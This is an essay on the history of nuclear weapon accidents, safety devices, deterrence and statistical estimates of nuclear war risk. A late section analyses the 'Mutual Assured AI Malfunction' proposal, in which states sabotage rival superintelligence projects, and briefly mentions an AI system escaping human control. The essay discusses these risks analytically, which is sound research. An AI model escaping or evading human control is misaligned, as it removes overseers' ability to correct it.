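On 24 January 1961 the right wing of a B-52 bomber failed over Goldsboro, North Carolina. As the plane broke up, two hydrogen bombs fell out. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation estimates that the resulting explosion could have equalled nearly 3.8 million tons of TNT.

The breakup triggered mechanical steps that normally need a person, and both bombs began the arming sequence. The first bomb's parachute opened, and the bomb landed almost undamaged. It did not explode because its arm/safe switch was set to "safe". The second bomb fell without a parachute, so it never completed an earlier step in the sequence. The impact turned its switch to "armed" but also ruined the switch's contacts.

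The breakup had also pulled cords that removed safety pins. General Power had wanted to get rid of these cords for operational reasons, but doing so would also have made the bombs safer, so readiness and safety did not always conflict.

In 1969 Parker Jones, a safety engineer at Sandia, reviewed the accident. Wellerstein (2013), in *The final switch*, explains that Jones corrected several errors in a popular account of it but confirmed the main claim. Three of the first bomb's four safety mechanisms had failed to stop the sequence, leaving only what Jones called a "simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch". He did not trust that switch, because shorted wires or human error had left it on in other weapons during flights. He concluded that the bomb was not safe enough to carry on such flights.

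Maggelet (2013), in *Goldsboro 19 steps away from detonation*, calls the alarm over the accident "unfounded hysteria". He argues that the bomb was much more than one step from exploding, because two crew members had to send power to the switch before it could turn to "arm". The switch was designed to work this way, and a 1961 Sandia report confirms that the first bomb's switch did. But the second bomb's switch turned without any action by the crew. Maggelet shows that "one step away" is misleading if it suggests that the last switch nearly failed that day, but he doesn't show that the switch would have worked in the next crash.

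### Palomares, Thule, Damascus and Minot

On 17 January 1966 a B-52 collided with its refuelling tanker over Palomares, on the coast of Spain, and seven of the eleven crew died. The bomber carried four hydrogen bombs. One landed largely intact, and another fell into the sea and was not recovered by the Navy until April. The conventional explosive in the others went off and scattered plutonium over the countryside. The Defense Department's summary lists two such explosions, while the National Security Archive lists three. The United States removed about 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation. Lewis Strauss, head of the Atomic Energy Commission, had warned in 1958 that a crash with sealed-pit weapons could lead to this kind of clean-up.

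Two years later, on 21 January 1968, fire broke out aboard a B-52 near the American base at Thule, Greenland. Six of the seven crew survived, but the plane crashed on the sea ice, destroying all four of its bombs and again spreading radioactive material. The United States then stopped flying nuclear weapons on airborne alert, seven years after Goldsboro. It cited the accidents, the cost of the flights, and the arrival of missiles that made the flights less necessary.

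At both Palomares and Thule the protection against a nuclear explosion held, and the protection against contamination failed.

On 18 September 1980, a repairman working on a Titan II missile at Damascus, Arkansas, dropped a heavy wrench socket, which fell about seventy feet, bounced and pierced a fuel tank. About eight and a half hours later, fuel vapour exploded in the silo. The blast killed one airman, injured 21 other people, blew off a 740-ton door and threw the warhead about 600 feet. The warhead, which had an estimated yield of nine million tons of TNT, was recovered intact. The journalist Eric Schlosser's history of American nuclear safety, *Command and Control* (2013), centres on this accident. According to Unredacted's *Document Friday* (2013), it prompted the Defense Department to compile its list of 32 accidents.

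In August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded six cruise missiles onto a B-52 without realising that they had nuclear warheads, and the crew flew them to Louisiana. Ahn, Davydov and colleagues (2015), in *Nuclear Scholars Initiative*, report that the weapons were unguarded and unaccounted for over 36 hours, and that staff broke the rules at both bases. If the plane had crashed, nobody on board would have known to follow the emergency procedures for nuclear weapons. The flight did not test the warheads' own safety devices, but it showed that several procedures, each meant to catch mistakes in the others, could all fail on the same day, even in a force with six decades of practice.

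### How the safety devices work

A sealed-pit weapon contains a core of fissile material inside conventional explosive. To cause a nuclear explosion, the conventional explosive must go off at several points at once and squeeze the core evenly. A fire or crash is likely to set it off at only one point, which blows the core apart instead. Engineers call a weapon one-point safe if the chance of a nuclear explosion when that happens is below one in a million. The idea was gaining support by 1959, and Carl Walske, the Pentagon official responsible for atomic energy, made it a requirement in 1968.

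Walske also set limits on the chance that a fault in a weapon would set it off before anyone had sent the signal to prepare it for use:

- one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime, in normal storage and handling
- one in a million per accident, in abnormal conditions such as a fire or crash

The limit for accidents applies once an accident has already happened, so a weapon cannot meet it just because planes rarely crash. Earlier thinking was much looser. One Defense Department study recommended a maximum chance of one in 125 per year for atomic bombs, on the assumption that the public would accept accidental nuclear explosions about as often as major natural disasters.

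Setting the limits was easier than proving that any weapon met them. Sandia's new safety group found there had been too few accidents to calculate a failure rate, and that nobody understood how the parts behaved in a fire. The engineers burned and crushed components, and found that circuit boards and wires behaved in ways that contradicted basic assumptions of the designs. They responded with an approach called Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety.

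Its first principle is isolation, which means using barriers to keep stray electricity away from the parts that set off the explosive. A strong link is a switch in that barrier. It lets energy through only if it receives a complicated signal that an accident is extremely unlikely to produce, and it locks in the safe position if it receives a wrong one. No barrier can survive every fire, so the designers also include a weak link, a part that the weapon needs to detonate and that is built to fail in a fire before the strong link does.

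Both devices are passive, so they work without a crew member noticing the danger or a computer classifying it. This is a large advantage over the procedures that failed at Minot. Engineers can also test the devices by heating and crushing them. The results are more likely to hold in a real accident than tests of an AI model's safeguards are to hold in use, because people deliberately look for ways past those safeguards.

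The designers reach one in a million by combining several layers. If each of two layers fails once in a thousand accidents, and the failures are independent, both fail together in

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

of accidents. The result depends heavily on independence. Suppose some shared cause, such as a very hot fire, makes the second layer fail half the time when the first has failed. The chance of losing both is then 1/1,000 × 1/2, or one in 2,000, which is 500 times worse. Weaver acknowledges that independence becomes harder to ensure as a design becomes more complex.

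The main benefit of insensitive high explosive is that an accident is much less likely to scatter plutonium, as happened at Palomares and Thule. *DoD nuclear mishaps*, Reese's 1986 guide for a military medical course, describes the explosive as a new material in the latest weapons that would not explode on impact or in a fire.

Coded locks are meant to prevent a different danger, that people who have a working weapon will use it without authority. In late 1960 Harold Agnew, a senior scientist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, visited an airbase where German pilots had virtual control of American bombs on their planes. He asked the young American guard what he would do if the pilots ran out to take off without permission. The guard wasn't sure, so Agnew advised him to shoot at the bombs. Coded locks are a much better safeguard than relying on a guard, but the military was slow to use them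 everywhere. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, told Burr that Minuteman missiles had no such codes until 1977.

### Defects that stayed in service

Sandia's engineers had worked out the new safety approach by the early 1970s. In 1974 Glenn Fowler and Robert Peurifoy took burned circuit boards to Washington to show officials how existing weapons might behave in a fire. A former colleague recalled that military officials thought there was already "enough safety" and that people were indignant at the laboratories for exposing problems with their own weapons. Donald Cotter, a senior Pentagon official who had worked at Sandia, responded, "It's our stockpile. We think it's safe," according to several of Schlosser's sources.

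A formal review in the mid-1970s could not establish how unsafe the weapons were in some kinds of accident. One possible conclusion was that the whole stockpile needed replacing. Senior officials instead decided that more studies and gradual improvements as new weapons arrived were acceptable, since no weapon had ever gone off by accident. They were applying the argument from survival to bombs still in service. Experts at Sandia found this reasoning disturbing, because the clean record was compatible with the faults they had just discovered.

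They singled out four weapons for urgent attention: the B-28 and B53 bombs, the Nike-Hercules air defence missile and the Genie air-to-air rocket. The Defense Department accepted their recommendations in principle in 1979 and made some changes, but a Sandia history covering the years up to 1986 still listed all four as a concern. In 1990, more than twenty years after engineers first recommended the enhanced safety design, only half of the American stockpile had it.

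Cost was part of the reason, since almost every weapon needed changes. But the services had spent heavily for years to fly bombs on airborne alert, and they found money more readily for keeping weapons ready to use than for preventing accidental or unauthorized detonation.

### Sagan's test of two theories

The political scientist Scott Sagan used the history of American nuclear weapons to compare two theories of accidents in *The Limits of Safety* (1993).

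The sociologist Charles Perrow's normal-accident theory holds that some systems will occasionally fail however hard people try to prevent it. Their parts interact in ways that nobody foresees, which Perrow called interactive complexity, and they are tightly coupled, so a failure spreads faster than anyone can stop it. Adding a backup can make such a system less safe by introducing new interactions.

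High-reliability theory is more hopeful. It grew out of studies of organisations that do dangerous work with very few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. The researchers credited backup systems, constant training, leaders who put safety first, and staff with the authority to act on problems they notice. On this view, an organisation that does these things well can make even a hazardous technology very safe.

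Sagan looked at how the near misses happened, because the lack of an accidental detonation might seem to favour high-reliability theory. According to Ahn and colleagues, he concluded that normal-accident theory fits American nuclear weapons better. Military discipline, which should have helped, could also encourage secrecy, excessive loyalty and disdain for outside experts, and sometimes led people to cover up safety problems.

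Thule shows how a backup can create its own danger. The bomber was there because the Air Force kept a B-52 flying over the base's early-warning station so its crew could report what had happened if the station went silent. If the plane had crashed into the station, headquarters would have lost contact with both at once, just as it might in a Soviet attack.

Todd La Porte, one of the leading high-reliability researchers, replied in *A Strawman Speaks Up* (1994) that he and his colleagues had described how certain organisations achieve unusual reliability, and had not claimed that good organisation can rule accidents out. This is a fair defence of their research, but it gives little comfort to anyone relying on such organisations to prevent a disaster that must never happen.

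Normal-accident theory has a different weakness. It predicts that an accident will happen eventually but not when, so its defenders can always say that a record without accidents is too short. Sagan avoided much of this problem by examining how the organisations behaved, because the two theories make different predictions about that behaviour. His evidence about it is strong, as is the later evidence from Sandia, where engineers learned quickly from accidents while the institutions that owned the weapons took decades to act. The evidence is weaker on how likely a detonation was, because neither theory gives a probability.

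Both theories are mainly about organisations, and they leave out much of what protects a modern warhead. Strong and weak links still work when an organisation mishandles its weapons, as the Air Force did at Minot. An organisation has to pay for them and install them, but after that they don't depend on everyone's judgement.

### Better evidence than the absence of war

The absence of an accidental nuclear detonation is better evidence of management than the absence of nuclear war. First, investigators could examine the wreckage after an accident and see which safety device had prevented a detonation, but a war that did not happen leaves no wreckage to examine. Second, fear of retaliation, the main rival explanation for peace, cannot stop a burning bomb from exploding. Third, people would probably have survived to record a failure. An accidental explosion at Goldsboro would have been a disaster,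 but it would not have ended the world unless someone had mistaken it for an attack, so the clean record owes little to survivorship bias.

Management deserves more credit in some periods than in others. Before sealed-pit weapons, keeping the capsule out of the bomb made a nuclear explosion impossible, and the people who set that rule deserve full credit. There is also good reason to think weapons with the enhanced design are safe, based on tests and an understanding of how they fail. The years between are much less reassuring, because thousands of weapons relied on devices that their designers later judged inadequate. Luck may partly explain why no accident in those years caused a nuclear explosion.

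The accident record is too small to show how safe the weapons were. If each of the sixteen or so accidents with complete weapons had carried a one in twenty chance of a nuclear explosion, there would still have been a 44 per cent chance of getting through all of them without one. One in twenty is 50,000 times Walske's limit of one in a million. The case for the safety of today's American weapons therefore rests on how engineers built and tested them, and outsiders have no comparable evidence about most other countries' weapons.

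## Deterrence and the absence of war between great powers since 1945

Safety devices cannot stop a leader from ordering a nuclear attack. Many people think leaders have not done so since 1945 mainly because they fear retaliation. Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening unacceptable retaliation. Its defenders also credit it with the long peace, the absence of direct large-scale war between great powers since 1945. If they are right, deterrence helps explain why humanity survived the bomb, but its protection depends on keeping people under threat of nuclear attack.

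### How the threat works

A government that is thinking of attacking has to weigh what it would gain against what it might lose. If the gain is G, the loss from retaliation is L and the probability of retaliation is p, attacking makes no sense as long as

p × L > G

Nuclear retaliation would do so much damage that even a small chance of it can deter an attack. If the attacker would lose a thousand times what it hoped to gain, a chance of retaliation just above one in a thousand is enough to deter it. This assumes that the attacker weighs the possible gain against the expected loss and estimates the chance of retaliation roughly correctly.

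The victim also needs a secure second strike, meaning enough surviving weapons to retaliate after a surprise attack. The superpowers put some of their missiles in buried silos and others on submarines, which are very hard to find. Without such forces, each side in a crisis would be tempted to fire first. Both sides must also remain vulnerable, because a country that could shoot down the retaliation would have little to fear from attacking. The United States and the Soviet Union therefore signed a treaty in 1972 limiting their defences against missiles.

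A country's threat to retaliate against an all-out attack is easy to believe, because it would have little left to lose. The United States' threat to start a nuclear war over West Berlin was much harder to believe, because a president who did so would be inviting the destruction of American cities. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) called his solution to this problem "the threat that leaves something to chance". A leader can threaten a rival by doing something that might lead to nuclear war by accident, such as raising the alert level or sending warships to confront the other side's, without promising to start one on purpose. The rival then has to decide whether Berlin is worth, say, a 2 per cent chance of annihilation.

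This kind of deterrence works only if leaders really can lose control. If Kennedy and Khrushchev had had complete control of every submarine and pilot in October 1962, each could have counted on the other not to start a nuclear war, and both would have had less reason to back down. Kennedy didn't know about the nuclear torpedo on B-59, but he knew that such things could happen.

A leader who follows Schelling's advice deliberately raises the risk of nuclear war and relies on the other side to give way in time, which makes it awkward to count deterrence as successful management. Deterring an all-out attack doesn't require this extra risk, but the superpowers also used nuclear threats to protect their allies.

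RJISSF's *Policy Roundtable II-5*, a discussion among scholars of international security, notes that Schelling's strategy assumes a strong possibility of inadvertent war, one that nobody decides to start. The historian Marc Trachtenberg doubted that leaders lose control of events so easily, even in July 1914. If he is right, the close calls of the Cold War were less dangerous than they look, but threats that relied on this risk were also less effective. McDermott, who studies the psychology of nuclear crises, emphasises that leaders differ in how much risk they tolerate and how well they control their emotions, so a threat that makes one leader retreat may not work on another. An August article in War Room (2026), the online journal of the US Army War College, still recommended Schelling's strategy as a way to deter a Chinese attack on Taiwan.

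### Other explanations for the long peace

The historian John Lewis Gaddis popularised the term "long peace" in a 1986 article. Nuclear weapons were only one of the causes he suggested. He also pointed to the simple two-sided structure of the Cold War, to spy satellites, which made it harder to prepare an attack in secret, and to unwritten rules such as not attacking the other superpower's forces directly.

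The political scientist Kenneth Waltz gave nuclear weapons far more credit for the absence of war between great powers. He argued in 1981 that the destruction a nuclear war would cause is so obvious that even reckless leaders become cautious, and that the slow spread of nuclear weapons to more countries might therefore make the world safer. The best evidence for his view is that the superpowers repeatedly avoided war with each other, even though earlier great powers had fought with less provocation. The United States and the Soviet Union had opposing ideologies, large armies facing each other across a divided Germany, and one crisis after another.

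John Mueller, another political scientist, argued in 1988 that nuclear weapons were essentially irrelevant to keeping the peace. In his view, the winners of the Second World War were mostly content with what they had, and they had just seen the damage a war could do almost entirely without nuclear weapons. But Europeans remembered the First World War in 1939 and still went to war. Mueller could reply that most of them didn't want another war and that Hitler was unusual, but then peace depends on no one like him coming to power again.

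Trade is a weaker explanation for the peace. The United States and the Soviet Union traded little, and Gaddis thought their economic independence from each other helped. *Can trade and security alliance help reduce interstate war?* reworks an earlier study of armed disputes, using wars instead, and finds no effect, but wars are so rare that this kind of test could easily miss one. Alliances probably mattered more between the superpowers, since they made it clear who would fight for whom. But NATO, the main Western alliance, relied on an American nuclear guarantee, so its effect is hard to separate from that of the bomb.

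Norms may have helped as well. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald is the best-known defender of the idea that there is a nuclear taboo, a widespread feeling that using these weapons is unthinkable. The United States did not use nuclear weapons in Vietnam, and Britain did not use them against Argentina in 1982, even though neither opponent had nuclear weapons to retaliate with. But there were other reasons for restraint, including the Soviet Union's support for North Vietnam and the likely anger of allies. A taboo on using nuclear weapons also doesn't explain why the great powers haven't fought each other with conventional ones.

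### Whether there is anything to explain

Before judging how much each cause contributed to the long peace, one should check that it is more than luck. This is surprisingly hard because most wars are small and a few are enormous.

*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) restates a test that Clauset had published the year before. He compared the 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 in the Correlates of War database with a model that Lewis Fry Richardson proposed in the 1940s. The smallest of these wars killed 1,000 people in battle and the largest, the Second World War, killed about 16.6 million. In Richardson's model, wars start at random at a constant rate, and their sizes follow a power law. For wars above about 7,000 battle deaths, Clauset estimated that the probability of a war with x deaths is proportional to x^−1.53.

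About 30 per cent of wars that reach a given number of battle deaths also reach ten times that number. Out of 100 wars with at least 10,000 battle deaths, one would expect about 30 to reach 100,000, nine to reach a million and two or three to reach ten million. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed. The few largest wars account for most of the deaths, and they are the wars whose absence people want to explain. Because they are so rare, a long gap between them could be due to a change in the world or to chance.

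Clauset called a war large if it was among the deadliest quarter of wars, with at least 26,625 battle deaths. There were 19 from 1823 to 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and only five from 1940 to 2003, or one every 12.8 years. To see whether chance could produce such a lull, he kept the real starting dates, gave each war a size drawn at random from the whole record, and repeated this many times. In this model, the chance of a lull at least as long and as peaceful as the real one was 62 per cent.

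He then extended the simulations into the future. If large wars continue at the slower postwar rate, it will take about a century from 2003 before the lull is too long to attribute to chance by the usual statistical standard. With no large wars after 2003, it would have taken only a few decades less, but Russia's invasion of Ukraine has already ruled out that scenario.

Clauset ruled out only a dramatic change, and he acknowledged that 95 wars make for a weak test. His data also cover wars between any two states, not just great powers. He suggested that peace among the European powers might have coincided with more wars in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia, which would have kept the world total steady.

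Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, went much further back, to 565 conflicts with more than 3,000 casualties between AD 1 and 2015. Many of the casualty figures are rough, and estimates for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China, for example, range from 8 million to 36 million. Cirillo and Taleb repeated their analysis with some conflicts left out and with different estimates, and the distribution of casualties still had a heavy tail. Conflicts with at least five million casualties occurred about 93 years apart on average. If they occur at random at that rate, there is a 52 per cent chance of going sixty years without one, so a gap of that length is very weak evidence that the world has become safer. Cirillo and Taleb concluded that the data are not evidence for or against a real change.

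The political scientist Bear Braumoeller was sceptical too. In *Only the Dead* (2019) he found no sign that wars had become less likely to grow very deadly, although countries did start fewer conflicts after the Cold War.

Other researchers do find a change. Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, used a method that searches for shifts in the distribution of war sizes without assuming their dates in advance. After testing it on simulated data where they knew the answer, they applied it to the real data and found shifts at around 1910 and 1950, and also around the 1830s and 1994. Cunen and Hjort (2020), in *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources*, describe a study they wrote with a colleague that found a shift some time after the Second World War, when the typical war became less deadly and the tail of the distribution less heavy. They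 tried to improve the dating by adding counts of how often writers used words like "pacifist", but the weight they gave these counts was partly subjective. An earlier analysis by Hjort, cited by Fagan and colleagues, made 1965 the most likely date.

Part of this disagreement is about which period to compare the postwar decades with. They look fairly ordinary compared with the whole period since 1823, but very peaceful compared with 1910 to 1950. The findings of Fagan and colleagues fit the end of an exceptionally violent period about as well as they fit a new era of peace.

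Even proof of a shift toward less war would not show that deterrence caused it. A shift in 1950 would fit poorly with an explanation based on mutual vulnerability, because the Soviet Union had only recently tested its first bomb and could not have destroyed the United States. A shift in 1965 would fit much better, and one in 1994 would hardly fit at all.

### Pairs of nuclear states

A more direct test compares pairs of countries with and without nuclear weapons. Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, found that war was more likely when only one country in a pair had them and less likely when both did.

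*Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (Bell and Miller, 2015) challenged earlier work implying that two nuclear states were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war. According to LSE (2013), Bell and Miller found that a computational error had inflated the effect by a factor of several million. Using methods they considered more suitable, they found that pairs of nuclear states were not significantly less likely to fight wars than other pairs.

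This doesn't prove that nuclear weapons have no effect. Today's nine nuclear states make only 36 pairs, and many of those, such as Britain and France, have no reason to fight anyway. With so few relevant cases, even a large effect could fail to be statistically significant.

Bell and Miller also found more low-level conflict, though not more war, in pairs where only one country had the bomb. They thought this was because countries expand their interests after acquiring nuclear weapons. *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?* disputes the finding, arguing that it depends heavily on including every possible pair of states and on questionable assumptions about how comparable they are.

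How secure nuclear weapons are against a first strike may matter as much as who has them. In the model in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager, 2024), conventional war becomes much less likely when one side has an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons. If this is right, governments face a trade-off, because secure nuclear forces make nuclear war less likely but also make it safer to start a conventional war.

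### Fighting since 2025

Recent fighting shows how much war can happen under nuclear deterrence. In May 2025 India and Pakistan attacked each other with missiles, drones and artillery for four days, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-held Kashmir. In June Israel bombed Iran, Iran fired missiles at Israeli cities although Israel has nuclear weapons, and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. That same month Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, attacked nuclear-capable Russian bombers with drones. Russia's war in Ukraine continued into 2026.

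None of this fighting was a direct large-scale war between great powers, so it did not end the long peace. Nobody used a nuclear weapon, and India and Pakistan stopped fighting within days, which defenders of deterrence can cite in its favor. But the threat of retaliation did not prevent missile and drone strikes on nuclear-armed countries, and every such exchange is another opportunity for a false alarm.

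### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang proposed an AI counterpart to nuclear deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A country that built superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, could lose control of it and endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate everyone else. They argue that rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it was finished, and that a government that expected this would not start the race.

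The sabotage could begin with spying and secret tampering, then escalate to open cyberattacks on a datacentre's cooling or power supply and finally to missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues think no country could reliably protect itself. A buried datacentre could take three to five times as long to build and would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

They compare this with mutual assured destruction, but they don't expect it to stay stable without effort. It needs several conditions:

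- Rivals can detect a dangerous project in time and disable it.
- Each side knows that the other is ready to do so, and knows which steps would come before missiles.
- Countries agree not to fortify their datacentres, much as the superpowers agreed to limit missile defences, and build them far from cities.
- Governments can tell a bid for dominance from ordinary commercial AI.
- Terrorists and reckless regimes cannot get large numbers of AI chips.

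Hendrycks and colleagues claim that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers, which seems premature. Datacentres may well be easy to sabotage, but this will not deter governments until they expect a rival to do it. Some of the cyberattacks that Hendrycks and colleagues favour would also leave few signs of intrusion. That would reduce the diplomatic fallout, but a government that mistakes sabotage for a software bug will not learn to fear it.

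The nuclear record also supports MAIM less than the name suggests. A government that ignores MAIM may lose a datacentre rather than its cities, so L in the inequality above is much smaller than in the nuclear case. G is enormous for anyone who expects superintelligence to bring lasting dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that officials afraid of falling behind might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. The threat of losing a datacentre seems unlikely to deter such officials. Sabotage might still stop their project, but only after deterrence had failed.

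Timing is another problem. A country with missile submarines can wait until it is sure it is under attack, but a country watching a rival's AI project may lose its chance to respond once the project succeeds. That gives it a reason to act early on doubtful intelligence, as leaders do when they launch on warning. The intelligence is likely to be doubtful because a dangerous training run can use much the same chips and buildings as a commercial one. Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using AI to carry them out without exposing secrets. But they require the rivals to cooperate, and part of MAIM's appeal was that it could work without lengthy treaty negotiations.

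A mistake could do great harm, because missiles aimed at an American or Chinese datacentre would land in a country with nuclear weapons, which might retaliate. That risk makes the threat to strike less believable, as it did with West Berlin, and a government could again try to make its threat believable by leaving something to chance.

Even if its threat is unreliable, MAIM might still make a government hesitate to announce a crash programme, and a delay would give everyone more time to make AI safe. Its value probably depends on how suddenly one country could pull ahead. If progress is gradual, no single project may seem worth attacking, and if it is very sudden, spies may not notice in time.

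Deterrence also restrains only those who fear retaliation. Schelling observed in *The Art of Commitment* that a threat is useless against someone who cannot hear it, understand it or control himself. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that this limit applies to terrorists, so they want to keep advanced chips away from such groups. An AI system that had escaped human control might understand a threat but have no cities to lose. MAIM is a threat against governments that might build such a system, so it has to work before the system exists.

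## What the record says about risk, skill and luck

The claim that institutions manage nuclear weapons implies that the yearly chance of nuclear war has been low. If the chance was high, people avoided war by luck. The number of years without a nuclear war makes a very high yearly chance unlikely, but it is consistent with a wide range of lower chances.

### Eighty-one years without a nuclear war

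Suppose that the chance of a nuclear war is the same every year, and call it p. The chance of getting through one year without a war is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through the 81 years since 1945 is

(1 − p)^81

The last column of the table gives the chance of at least one war in the next 85 years, roughly the lifetime of a child born now.

| Yearly chance of nuclear war | Chance of 81 years without one | Chance of at least one in the next 85 years |
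|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 8% |
| 1% | 44% | 57% |
| 3% | 8% | 92% |
| 10% | 0.02% | 99.99% |

A yearly risk of 10 per cent is almost impossible to reconcile with the record. Statisticians often set an upper bound by rejecting any yearly risk p that would have given a record this clean less than a one in twenty chance. Solving (1 − p)^81 = 0.05 puts this 95 per cent upper bound at about 3.6 per cent a year.

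The record can't establish that the risk is low, because 81 years without a nuclear war would be unsurprising at an annual risk of 0.1 per cent and not very surprising at 1 per cent. The chances of such a run are about 92 per cent and 44 per cent respectively. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, someone who began by thinking the two risks equally likely should now think the lower one about twice as likely as the higher, which is a small shift for eight decades of evidence. Bringing the upper bound down to 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 years without a nuclear war.

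Bunn (2026) points out in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* that even a 0.1 per cent annual risk is not negligible, because it adds up. Over a thousand years, it comes to a 63 per cent chance of at least one war.

The assumption of a constant risk is also false. If the Cuban missile crisis had a one in three chance of ending in nuclear war and every other year had a 0.1 per cent chance, the chance of getting through all 81 years would be about 62 per cent, higher than with a steady annual risk of 1 per cent. The record fits one very dangerous month and 80 fairly safe years at least as well as it fits a constant moderate danger, and the two imply very different forecasts for next year.

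### Hellman's teetering coin

No passenger had died in a crash of Concorde, the supersonic airliner, until July 2000, when a tyre burst and ruptured a fuel tank, the fuel caught fire, and the plane crashed. The engineer Martin Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, uses this crash, Concorde's only fatal one, to explain how to estimate the risk of a disaster that hasn't happened yet. Before the crash, Concorde's tyres had been failing ten to a hundred times as often as those of other airliners, and more than a tenth of the failures had pierced a tank. An analyst could have combined those rates with data on fires in other aircraft and seen the danger in advance.

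Hellman applies the same idea to nuclear deterrence by treating each year as a coin toss, where tails means no war. A coin that drops straight onto tails every time is probably weighted toward tails. But in 1962 the coin teetered on its edge before it fell, and recording only the result leaves that information out.

If each close call has a chance q of ending in war, the chance that ten in a row end safely is (1 − q)^10. *The chance of accidental nuclear war has been going down* (Wildeford, 2022) counts ten accidental incidents and puts q at about 5 per cent, which makes the chance of ten safe endings 60 per cent. If q were 20 per cent, that chance would be only 11 per cent. The 95 per cent upper bound on q is about 26 per cent, so ten safe endings don't rule out a substantial risk of war from each incident.

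The 5 per cent estimate comes from a starting guess of roughly 10 per cent, lowered to allow for the ten incidents. The formula gives the guess about as much weight as the incidents. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who commented on the post, thought the starting guess was rather high.

The yearly risk of war is the rate of dangerous events multiplied by the chance that such an event escalates. Hellman counts one major crisis, Cuba, in the 66 years from 1955, when both superpowers had thousands of warheads, to 2021. The chance of escalation is much harder to settle, even among men who were in the same meetings. Kennedy reportedly put the odds of war in 1962 at between one in three and even, his national security adviser McGeorge Bundy said one in 100, and another adviser, Douglas Dillon, recalled that they saw no real risk of a nuclear exchange. One crisis in 66 years with a one in three chance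 of war gives a risk of about 0.5 per cent a year, while Bundy's figure gives 0.015 per cent.

Hellman estimates the risk of nuclear war at about 1 per cent a year, give or take a factor of three. He thinks 10 per cent is too high because the world has survived this long. He thinks 0.1 per cent is too low because it would mean that present policies could continue for about a thousand years, through some fifteen crises like Cuba, before a war became likely. Whether that is implausible depends on the chance that each crisis leads to nuclear war, and nobody agrees on that figure. If the chance is one in three, the world would almost certainly not survive fifteen crises. At 5 per cent it would have a 46 per cent chance of surviving them, and at Bundy's 1 per cent, an 86 per cent chance. At that rate of crises, two in three would have to end in nuclear war for major crises alone to produce a risk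 of 1 per cent a year, which is more than Kennedy suggested. The lower end of Hellman's range is therefore easier to defend than the middle, unless smaller crises and accidents add a lot to the risk.

Some of Hellman's inputs are based on little more than counting how many people made each choice. In Kosovo in 1999, a British general refused an American general's order because he feared it could lead to fighting with Russian troops. Hellman puts the chance that the British general might have agreed with the order at roughly 50 per cent, because one of the two generals did. This isn't a good estimate, though it's hard to think of a better one.

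### A model of false alarms

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, used the multiplication method in much more detail for one route to war, in which the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack and fires back. They built a fault tree, a diagram that begins with the disaster and works back through what would have to go wrong. The model adds the rates of events that could each start a war, and multiplies the chances of things that must happen together. For a serious false alarm, the yearly risk is roughly

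alarms per year × chance that the alarm reaches the leader × chance that the leader launches

Their main inputs were:

- a yearly chance of a crisis like 1962 that was most likely 2 per cent and could be anything from 0 to 6 per cent, with each crisis lasting 13 to 30 days
- minor alarms in the American warning system, which numbered from 43 to 255 a year between 1977 and 1983
- serious alarms, which usually need a second type of sensor to agree with the first, and which came twice a year in three of those years and not at all in the other four
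- the time leaders would have to decide, which could be almost nothing if the missiles seemed to come from a nearby submarine

Barrett and colleagues assumed that the Russian system behaves much like the American one. They had almost no evidence about the chance that a leader would launch, so they began by treating every value between 0 and 100 per cent as equally likely, then updated on cases in which leaders had held back. Laplace's rule of succession rests on the same reasoning. Under that rule, the chance of failure on the next trial, after n trials without one, is 1/(n + 2). They knew of only one false alarm that had led a head of state to consider launching, the Norwegian rocket of 1995. With one such case, the rule gives a one in three chance that the next leader in that position would launch, but this figure mostly reflects the lack of evidence. Barrett and colleagues accept that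 this part of their method looks the weakest.

They ran the model 10,000 times with values drawn at random from these ranges. The median result was 0.9 per cent a year and the mean was 2 per cent. Ninety per cent of results fell between 0.02 and 7 per cent, a 350-fold range. If leaders never believe an alarm in calm times, the median falls to 0.3 per cent and the mean to 1 per cent.

The model is more useful for comparing precautions than for estimating how safe the world is. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have more time to check an alarm, and the model's median risk would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent. That comparison could be roughly right even if both figures are much too high.

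### Recent estimates

In *On Assessing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2021), James Scouras questions the validity of published estimates because they rest on intuition or very simple analysis. The estimates also cover different events, which casual estimates often fail to separate. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute sensibly asked 169 forecasters separate questions about nuclear catastrophe and human extinction through nuclear war.

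*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 110 experts and 41 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. It asked them how likely it was that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045. The experts' median answer was 5 per cent and the superforecasters' was 1 per cent. Superforecasters generally have the better record, but it comes from questions that were settled within a few years, and no one has a record of predicting nuclear wars.

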